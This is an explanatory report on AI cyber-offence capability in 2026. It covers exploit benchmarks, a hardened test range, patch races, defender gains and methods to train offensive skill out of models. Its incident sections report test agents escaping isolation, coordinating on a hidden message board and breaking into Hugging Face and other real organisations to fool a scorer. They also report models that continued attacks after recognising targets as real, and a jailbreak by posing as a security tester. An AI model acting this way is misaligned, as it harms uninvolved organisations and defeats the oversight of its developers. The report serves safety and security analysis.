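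OpenAI's models improved more sharply. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading model in the summer of 2026, with GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September. The ExploitBench scores come from Goryachev's *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026), and the rest come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
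| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests models on real software and hardware. Its difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard tasks than on the Easy ones. GPT-6 Astra still failed on some targets, as the zeros in the last row show.

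OpenAI's model got a perfect score on ExploitBench only a few months after Mythos Preview set the record with 21 of 41 flaws. OpenAI suspected that its model had seen some of the answers in training, because the flaws were old and exploits for many of them were public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test with 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this test and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

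The fall from 100% to 39% may mean that the model had memorised answers, or that the new flaws are harder to exploit. The original 41 were known or strongly suspected to allow code execution, while some of the recent ones may never allow it. But the model was dangerous even without memorised answers. During the test on recent flaws, it discovered two zero-days in V8 and used them in an exploit. In separate tests run by experts, it built an attack that broke out of a browser when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI gave the model its highest cyber rating, "Critical", partly because of this evidence.

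Open-weight models trailed on the hardest tasks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has since released the weights. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3's score came entirely from easier abilities, which are much less useful to an attacker. AISI also tested two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier.

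### A hardened network

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no weakness planted for the attacker to find. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for the corporate, management and research staff. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and software on the machines scans for malicious programs.

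AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports a test of whether models could break into a company's systems. Each model started on an attacker's machine that could reach the company's network but had no account on its systems. The model's only instruction was to obtain a scrambled copy of the password for the main administrator account in the research network. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

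*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. These samples are small, and a model that failed one time in five would still succeed twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. But the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

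GPT-6.2 Astra was also cheaper and faster than GPT-6 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides running existing hacking tools, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

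Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be against a company with similar protections. Nobody was watching the network, so a model could work for 15 hours without anyone responding. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the outer computers they were meant to break into first. AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so customers with ordinary access could not expect the same help.

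Other differences could make real attacks easier. AISI says that better tools, larger budgets or a human guiding the model might improve the results. Zero Energy also had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies accumulate. It ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations now use cloud services, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on those services.

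### When tests reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent internal model that it never meant to release. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access, but the agents could install software through a shared service. They left messages for one another in this service and used flaws in it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

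OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents first found ways to communicate and reach the internet during training in May, and that an OpenAI team noticed some of this. But the people who responded to an outage in early July didn't know how significant this activity was. They rebuilt the shared service, which happened to wipe the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

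On 10 July an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. The agents combined these with previously unknown flaws to run commands on the company's servers a day later. They eventually ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. From 13 July, they also attacked OpenAI's own research network and gained administrator access to part of it.

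Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that neither company knew who was behind the intrusion when Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about activity in its own systems on 19 July, and investigators linked that activity to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI has software that checks its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

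OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent coordinated much of the work and gave other agents hundreds of assignments.

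The agents already had the flags they needed, because they had worked out how the test generated them. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would reject a flag unless they had captured it through the intended flaw. Much of their effort went into fooling that check, and hundreds of agents attacked another company to get around it, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check.

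METR believes the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions online. The accounts overlap, since agents tried both. METR's investigation covered mainly 7 to 13 July, so it left out the training period and the later attack on OpenAI. The researchers spent six days at the company. They had to rely on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read most of the approximately 1,300 very long transcripts.

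The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the connection open, so the models didn't need to escape the environment to reach the internet.

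In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared the name of the fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real in every run but continued the attack.

Mythos 5 carried out a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches victims through software they install. It published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package within about an hour. Mythos 5 then used stolen login details to enter a security company's systems. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then persuaded itself that everything was staged, partly because the machines' date was 2026.

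The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before concluding that the target was real and stopping. Anthropic found it somewhat encouraging that its newest model was the one that stopped, but three unplanned incidents are too few to establish a trend.

These incidents provide evidence about real defenders, which the test ranges lack. Anthropic's models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. A test network with no defenders may therefore be more realistic than it looks, at least as a model of poorly protected companies. Hugging Face did notice the attack on its systems, which involved hundreds of cooperating agents using previously unknown flaws.

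California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The part that persistence played

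In a software migration, the persistence that customers pay for is usually safe, because a solution nearly always exists and the agent can find it within the customer's own code. But some of the flaws in ExploitGym can't lead to code execution at all, so an agent told to exploit one will run out of permitted methods. It can then give up, which is harmless, or continue with forbidden methods.

The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up on them, and OpenAI found that some turned to riskier strategies the longer they reasoned. Training had probably encouraged this behavior. In one of the training runs behind the internal model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the scoring system rewarded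 them for it.

Cooperation also made the agents more persistent. An agent that was stuck could leave its notes for others, and hundreds of agents could pursue an idea that one would have had to abandon. Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical in their reasoning, and left. Others objected but resumed when another agent told them to go ahead, even though that agent had no authority to give permission.

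Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that cyber tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them thousands of times, so even rare behaviour will appear. The six runs involved in Anthropic's incidents were about one in every 23,500 it searched. The company at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. A month later, it also blamed its models' readiness to do harm to complete a narrow task and to explain away evidence that their targets were real.

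To study the cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems, while the same model behaved less badly before that training. This suggests that rewarding cheating can lead a persistent model to break into systems without permission, although Anthropic doesn't regard such rewards as the only cause. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution. It also tells them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access, because a model that finds an open connection can treat the claim that it has no access as a mistake.

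Developers want models that persist at hard tasks without attacking systems they aren't authorised to access, but it is unclear how far OpenAI has achieved this. The company gave its models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation where they could also attack the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra never tried, and OpenAI reports that it still solved some of the tasks honestly. But later in September, the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. OpenAI had based its test on an incident it already knew about, so the model may have learned to avoid that kind of unauthorised attack but not others.

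## Have attackers or defenders gained more?

A simulated network stays the same while a model attacks it, but real defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own flaws. A stronger model can therefore help both sides. By December 2026, well-staffed software makers had the clearest measured gains. Spies and criminals had also used AI in real attacks, but nobody had published figures showing which side had gained more overall.

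### The defenders' advantages

A software company has the source code, the engineers who wrote it, and the chance to search it for flaws before release. If the company finds a flaw then, no customer needs a patch. Murphy and Stone cite a case in which Google used AI to find a bug in the database program SQLite that human reviewers had missed. The developers fixed it before the affected version came out.

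One repair can also protect many people. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit that would have let an attacker pass off a fake website as a bank's real one. The library's developers had to fix the flaw only once, though device makers still have to distribute the new version.

Defenders might even run out of flaws to fix. In a 2019 paper that Murphy and Stone summarise, Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that extra investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p, and defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they found and defenders missed, an average of 100 × p × (1 − p). If both sides' tools find 10% of the flaws, attackers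 have 9 left. At 50% they have 25, and at 99% they have about 1. In this model, improving both sides' tools helps attackers until the tools find half of the flaws, and helps defenders after that.

In the model, the program never changes and the two searches are independent. Real programs gain new flaws with each update, and fixing an old flaw sometimes creates a new one. Two searches with the same AI model would tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders if they search first.

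### The attackers' advantages

Defenders have to find every way into a system, while attackers need only one. Attackers can also fail often and still succeed. An attack that works on one company in a hundred is unlikely to work on a particular target, but someone who tries it on a thousand companies will get into about ten. Defenders have less room for error because a faulty patch can take a payment system offline. Careful companies therefore test patches before installing them, and attackers can exploit the unpatched flaw in the meantime.

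Cheaper attacks also put more organisations at risk. In Murphy and Stone's account, attackers weigh an attack's cost against its expected gain. For example, if a break-in takes $10,000 of skilled labour, attacking a firm that would pay a $5,000 ransom loses money, but the attack becomes profitable if an agent can do the work for $200. The threat of arrest has also deterred attackers. Investigators have often identified them through human habits, such as a group's reuse of its own malware. Code that a widely used model writes from scratch may contain fewer of these clues.

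A single flaw is often not enough, however, because a sandbox may still confine the attacker. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), human researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with the templates from which the browser's privileged part builds its objects. Mozilla locked the templates instead of fixing each case separately, which also protects users from flaws that nobody has found yet. When it later set AI models to look for escapes, it saw in its logs that they had tried this route many times and failed.

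### The race after a patch

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so its release starts a race between them and the owners who have to install it. Suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. After t days, the share still unpatched is 0.5 to the power t/30. An attacker who needs 20 days to turn the patch into an exploit finds about 63% of machines unpatched, and one who needs one day finds about 98%. Twenty days is close to the three weeks that human researchers in Ablon and Bogart's 2017 study took, on average, to write an exploit.

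Defenders would struggle to make up the difference by patching faster. If they patched half of the remaining machines every 15 days instead of every 30, an attacker who strikes after one day would still find 95% of machines unpatched. To get back to 63%, they would have to patch half of the remaining machines every day and a half, twenty times as fast as before. Faster patching helps more against later attacks. After 60 days, 25% of machines are still unpatched at the 30-day pace, compared with 6% at the 15-day pace.

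Keeping a flaw's details secret also delays attackers less than it used to. By convention, researchers publish the details about 45 days after a patch, when 35% of machines in the example would still be unpatched. But the patch is public from the first day, and a model that can work backwards from it can find the flaw without those details.

The example treats all owners alike, whereas Firefox normally updates itself and some servers go years without a patch. Attacks don't follow a smooth curve either. rfxn's *cPanel SessionScribe field notes*, a security firm's log from spring 2026, describes attacks on a flaw in cPanel, a control panel for web servers. The firm saw 17 days of quiet probing before the vendor disclosed the flaw, then a 72-hour surge after someone published a demonstration exploit. AI may have played no part in this, but the timing suggests that a few attackers knew about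 the flaw early and many others waited for someone else to write the exploit. Attackers with a model that can write exploits would not have to wait for someone to publish one.

### Flaws found and fixed in Firefox

In a typical month of 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in Firefox. The number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April. Early in this work, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports in two weeks. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that 22 of the bugs Mozilla fixed as a result were security flaws.

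Mythos Preview found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, an April release. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rated 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla doesn't usually build exploits to check these ratings. It assumes that certain kinds of crash could be dangerous, so some of the 180 may be useless to an attacker.

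Mozilla gives part of the credit to its own software for running the models. Earlier trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised too many false alarms to be practical. The new system makes the model write and run a test to demonstrate each suspected flaw, which filters out most wrong guesses. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said in an interview that there were "almost no false positives", according to TechRadar's *Mozilla says Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other AI models helped it identify*. Repairs still took a lot of human work, and more than 100 people contributed code.

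Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). The results support this for a browser with a large security team and quick updates, but they don't show that Firefox is running out of flaws. Mozilla said in May that it hadn't yet found them all, and Grinstead reported in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's results.

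### Project Glasswing and the maintainers

Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, mostly organisations that build or maintain important software. By 22 May 2026, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered high or critical in severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders couldn't check most of these findings because publishing the details would have helped attackers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticised this secrecy as a "trust us" approach and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched.

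More information is available about open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in this software. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures in a post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
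| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. The true backlog may be smaller than that number, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and may decide that others aren't worth fixing.

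Human labour is the main limit. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. That rate may not hold for the rest, since Anthropic prioritises the flaws that look most serious. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). About 63% of the reports went to maintainers without outside review, so the maintainers had to check those themselves.

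In an outside review for the security vendor VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found other problems by comparing the dashboard with the detailed ledger behind it. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws at the time, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Garrity also doubted the rate of confirmed flaws because Anthropic had withdrawn more entries than maintainers had fixed. That argument is weaker because Anthropic also withdraws entries when it edits and relists them.

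The volume of reports has strained the maintainers, who were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that repair their own code have moved faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that suggests repairs, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. These customers could approve their own changes and had paid staff to make them.

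### Documented attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of misuse. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The group used Claude Code for most stages of its intrusions, from reconnaissance to preparing stolen data for removal. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm testing defences, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*.

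Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but the share of human time saved was probably smaller, because people still have to choose the targets and check the agent's results. If the saving did reach 80% to 90%, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations, which would greatly ease the shortage of skilled attackers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers later operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russia-linked group used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the hackers broke into hotel Wi-Fi providers and redirected travellers to machines under the hackers' control. Anthropic linked the activity to Midnight Blizzard, a group that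 Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Midnight Blizzard was a capable group before it had Claude, so the campaign alone doesn't show the model's *marginal risk*, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. AI may add more to what people with fewer resources can do. Riley (2026) describes such a change in its headline, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*.

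These cases are a poor guide to how common misuse is. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and Martin points out that the company gave no figures for the total. Anthropic also sees only activity on its own service, so it would miss an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately. All the hacking cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved Fable or the Mythos-class models. The safeguards on the stronger models may have worked, but Fable 5 had been on sale only since June, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

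### The PHP flaws

The October 2026 disclosure of PHP2Shell, the pair of PHP flaws for which Calif built exploits with the help of AI, tested both attackers and defenders. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, planned to give fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release, so that many websites would be protected before attackers could study the patch. But details leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that the leaks turned a routine update into an emergency, and that some operators shut down their websites as a precaution.

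The patches came out on 21 October. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to confirm it was installed. Arghire reports that mass activity began soon after the release. By 26 October, one laboratory's decoy servers and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

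Most of those attempts were probably harmless. Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, recorded 35 successful attacks on his decoys, but he had set them up in a way that made the exploit easier. Nobody had publicly confirmed a real victim by 26 October. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency, then withdrew the claim two days later because it couldn't confirm how the attackers got in.

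Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, gives two reasons why the expected wave of attacks didn't come: enough details stayed secret for the big hosts to patch first, and the flaws were hard to exploit. Better models could make such flaws easier to exploit. The security firm Trail of Bits had already built an exploit that, according to its chief executive, worked on standard set-ups and gave full control of the machine, but the firm didn't release it. Whittaker thinks the attackers who struck before the patches came out had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

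The October patches also left related problems. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) describes another flaw, made public in November. If something interrupts PHP while it is replacing the data it keeps about a website's visitor, an attacker who controls the new data could run code on the server.

*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that by December, people in the industry were debating whether the alarm had been excessive. The lack of known victims doesn't settle the debate, since the alarm may have persuaded many owners to patch. PHP2Shell shows that defenders can limit the damage from a serious flaw when a few large companies control many of the affected machines.

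### Organisations that can't keep up

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

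This neglect may have made financial sense when skilled attackers were scarce and unlikely to target small companies. These companies also rarely pay for all the harm when someone steals their customers' data. Murphy and Stone find that companies tend to spend more on security after a successful attack, so many may not respond to cheaper attacks until they become victims.

Old systems can be hard to repair even when the owner wants to fix them. The October release fixed four branches of PHP, from 8.2 to 8.5. Anyone running a server on an older branch had to upgrade or find a fix elsewhere, and upgrading can break a website written for the old version. AI can help rewrite the code, but someone still has to know that the server exists, test the result and take responsibility if it fails.

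AI can leave organisations that are slow to patch their software worse off even while it helps defenders on average. Suppose that, out of 100 organisations, 80 are well defended and AI cuts their yearly chance of a break-in from 5% to 1%. The other 20 are slow to patch, and AI doubles their chance from 10% to 20%. The expected number of break-ins a year falls from 6 to 4.8, but the number at the slow organisations rises from 2 to 4. If those organisations include hospitals or water companies, total harm could rise even though there are fewer break-ins.

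Some small organisations benefit from the work of larger ones. A shop whose website ran on a major host could have received the PHP fix without doing anything. But a host can't repair a program the shop wrote itself, and Murphy and Stone note that many customers of large technology companies run such programs.

Maintainers of widely used software can be short of staff too. According to Whittaker, the PHP Foundation receives more bug reports than before but has about the same number of contributors. Its director told Reuters in October that it had one full-time staff member.

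### What would show the net effect

Counts of flaws found or attacks attempted can't show which side is ahead, because better tools on either side can raise them. The most direct measure would be the number of successful break-ins per thousand organisations, and the resulting losses, from before April 2026 onwards. The figures would have to separate large organisations from small ones to show the uneven effects in the example above. The method of detecting break-ins would also have to stay consistent, because organisations that start looking harder will find intrusions they would once have missed.

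Researchers could compare break-in rates among organisations that joined Project Glasswing early with those among similar organisations that joined later, since Anthropic planned to add partners over time. A low rate among the first partners alone would prove little, because they were already better defended than most organisations.

To measure how the speed of attackers and defenders is changing, researchers would need the date of the patch for each serious flaw, the date of the first working exploit, and the share of machines patched on each day in between. The UK survey measured only whether businesses had a policy on updates, and a business can have a policy without following it.

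It would also help to know how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If they rarely do, repairing thousands of obscure flaws prevents few attacks, and attackers may learn from each patch about a flaw they would have missed. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, so some overlap clearly exists. Overlap can also show whether flaws are running out. If two independent searches of a program find 200 and 100 flaws, with 50 in common, the second search found a quarter of the first search's flaws. If it also found about a quarter of all the flaws, the program has about 400 in total.

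To measure AI's contribution, investigators would have to record whether attackers used a model and what they used it for. AI developers now publish selected cases. They could also publish how many accounts they close for hacking, how many organisations the users of those accounts targeted, and how many of those organisations were broken into.

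## Can the offensive ability be trained out of a model?

Defenders would have less to fear from better models if developers could build a model that repairs software but can't break into it. Researchers have tried leaving harmful material out of the training data, removing knowledge after training, and training models to refuse. None of these methods has yet produced a strong coding model that can't find flaws. The ability to turn a flaw into a working exploit may be easier to keep out of a model, but nobody has tested this properly.

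A method meant to remove an ability may only hide it. A jailbreak may get a model to describe a technique it knows but normally refuses to describe, but not one it never learned. Researchers tell the two cases apart by *fine-tuning* the model, which means briefly training it further on a small set of examples. If a few examples bring the ability back, the method had only hidden it. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them.

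### Leaving material out of the training data

A language model learns most of what it knows in *pretraining*, by predicting the next word across a large collection of text. A developer can filter that collection by running a classifier over it and deleting the flagged documents, then train the model on the rest.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering in biology. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text without material about biological threats, then tried to teach them that material. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of it, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated skills from filtering. However, the models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search tool could look up what it hadn't learned. Stephen Casper, a co-author, therefore went too far when he said in a University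 of Oxford announcement (2025) that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities".

Filtering seems to work better as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. A developer could later teach the filtered model the subject fairly efficiently, for example to make a version for trusted users, but this would be expensive for an attacker.

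*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to limit a model's knowledge of four sensitive subjects, including cybersecurity. One is to filter the subject out of the training data. The other is a cheaper method called GRAM, which gives the model a small removable module for each subject. When the model trains on a security text, the security module always learns from it, but the shared parameters learn from it only about half of the time. The developer can then switch the module off for the public and leave it on for trusted users. In a model with 800 million parameters, switching a module off worked about as well as never training on the subject, and general performance barely changed. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any Claude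 model.

These results are weak evidence about hacking ability. The security material was about 40 million tokens of academic papers, which are easy to separate from ordinary code. The scores also measured how well the models predicted such papers, and a model that predicts them badly might still be able to write an exploit.

Much of the text that teaches hacking is hard to filter out of training data because bug reports, patches and manuals on computer memory are useful to programmers and attackers alike. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a developer must either miss some dangerous text or delete some useful text. The paper's strict filter for biology also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. An equally strict filter for hacking would remove much of what programmers write about bugs, and a model trained without that text would probably be worse at fixing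 them.

A looser filter misses some sensitive texts, and the model learns from them. Roland and colleagues tested this by labelling only half of their data. The filtered models then predicted the sensitive texts as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. With GRAM, the figure was 60%, apparently because the unlabelled texts mostly changed the modules that had already specialised in the subjects of those texts.

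### Removing knowledge after training

*Unlearning* is an attempt to remove some of a finished model's knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both a standard test for unlearning and a method called RMU. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity, while its activity on ordinary text stays nearly unchanged.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice test with about 1,990 questions on cybersecurity, 1,270 on biology and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). Successful unlearning should lower a model's score on a subject to about 25%, the expected score from guessing among four answers. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, should stay the same.

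Several methods do well by this standard. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered the cybersecurity score of a small open model, Zephyr-7B, from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU score fell by less than one point. But Zephyr-7B started only 18 points above random guessing, so it had little knowledge to remove. The method also redirects the model's internal activity as it runs and leaves its parameters unchanged, so anyone who has the parameters can run the model without the redirection.

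The exam is also a poor measure of hacking skill. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) found that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions weren't dangerous, including some about file permissions. Even the dangerous ones test facts, whereas writing an exploit takes many rounds of trial and error. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tests knowledge with part of the WMDP exam and skill with separate hacking challenges, where the model has a command line, Python and ten tries of 15 minutes each. A model could fail the exam after unlearning and still pass the challenges.

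Training out unwanted behaviour has done little measured harm to models' coding, but the tests have been easy. *UNBIND* (2026) aimed to stop two models from repeating particular programs they had memorised, which is much narrower than removing a skill. It cut their reproduction of the chosen code by at least 97%, and the models then solved at most two fewer problems on one standard set of short programming exercises and six fewer on another. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, which targeted WMDP's cybersecurity material, also reports little effect on related harmless abilities. Neither result shows how such training would affect an agent that has to debug a large program for a day.

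Later training usually undoes unlearning. Roland and colleagues used MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the forbidden text. They then fine-tuned the model on about half a million tokens per subject, roughly one-eightieth of what it was originally trained on, and this reversed most of the effect. The same fine-tuning did much less to restore knowledge that filtering or GRAM had kept out. This was a weak attack, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could partly restore the ability even in a filtered model.

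### Training the model to refuse

In refusal training, a developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and usually also on harmless requests paired with helpful answers. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Many developers also run classifiers outside the model, which don't change its knowledge.

Testers count how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model responded safely to 97.98% of harmful requests and refused 0.36% of harmless ones, averaged over 16 areas of the company's usage policy. Because these are averages, the refusal rate could be much higher for harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

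Lee, Han and Yun found such a problem in biology in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026). They trained an open model with 14 billion parameters to refuse dangerous questions, and its score on WMDP's biology section fell from 79.2% to 1.9%. Its average score on ordinary biology, virology and non-science subjects also fell, from 79.7% to 47.9%, and it refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. A model taught this crudely to refuse hacking requests would probably fail most often on debugging and security repairs, the coding tasks most similar to an attack.

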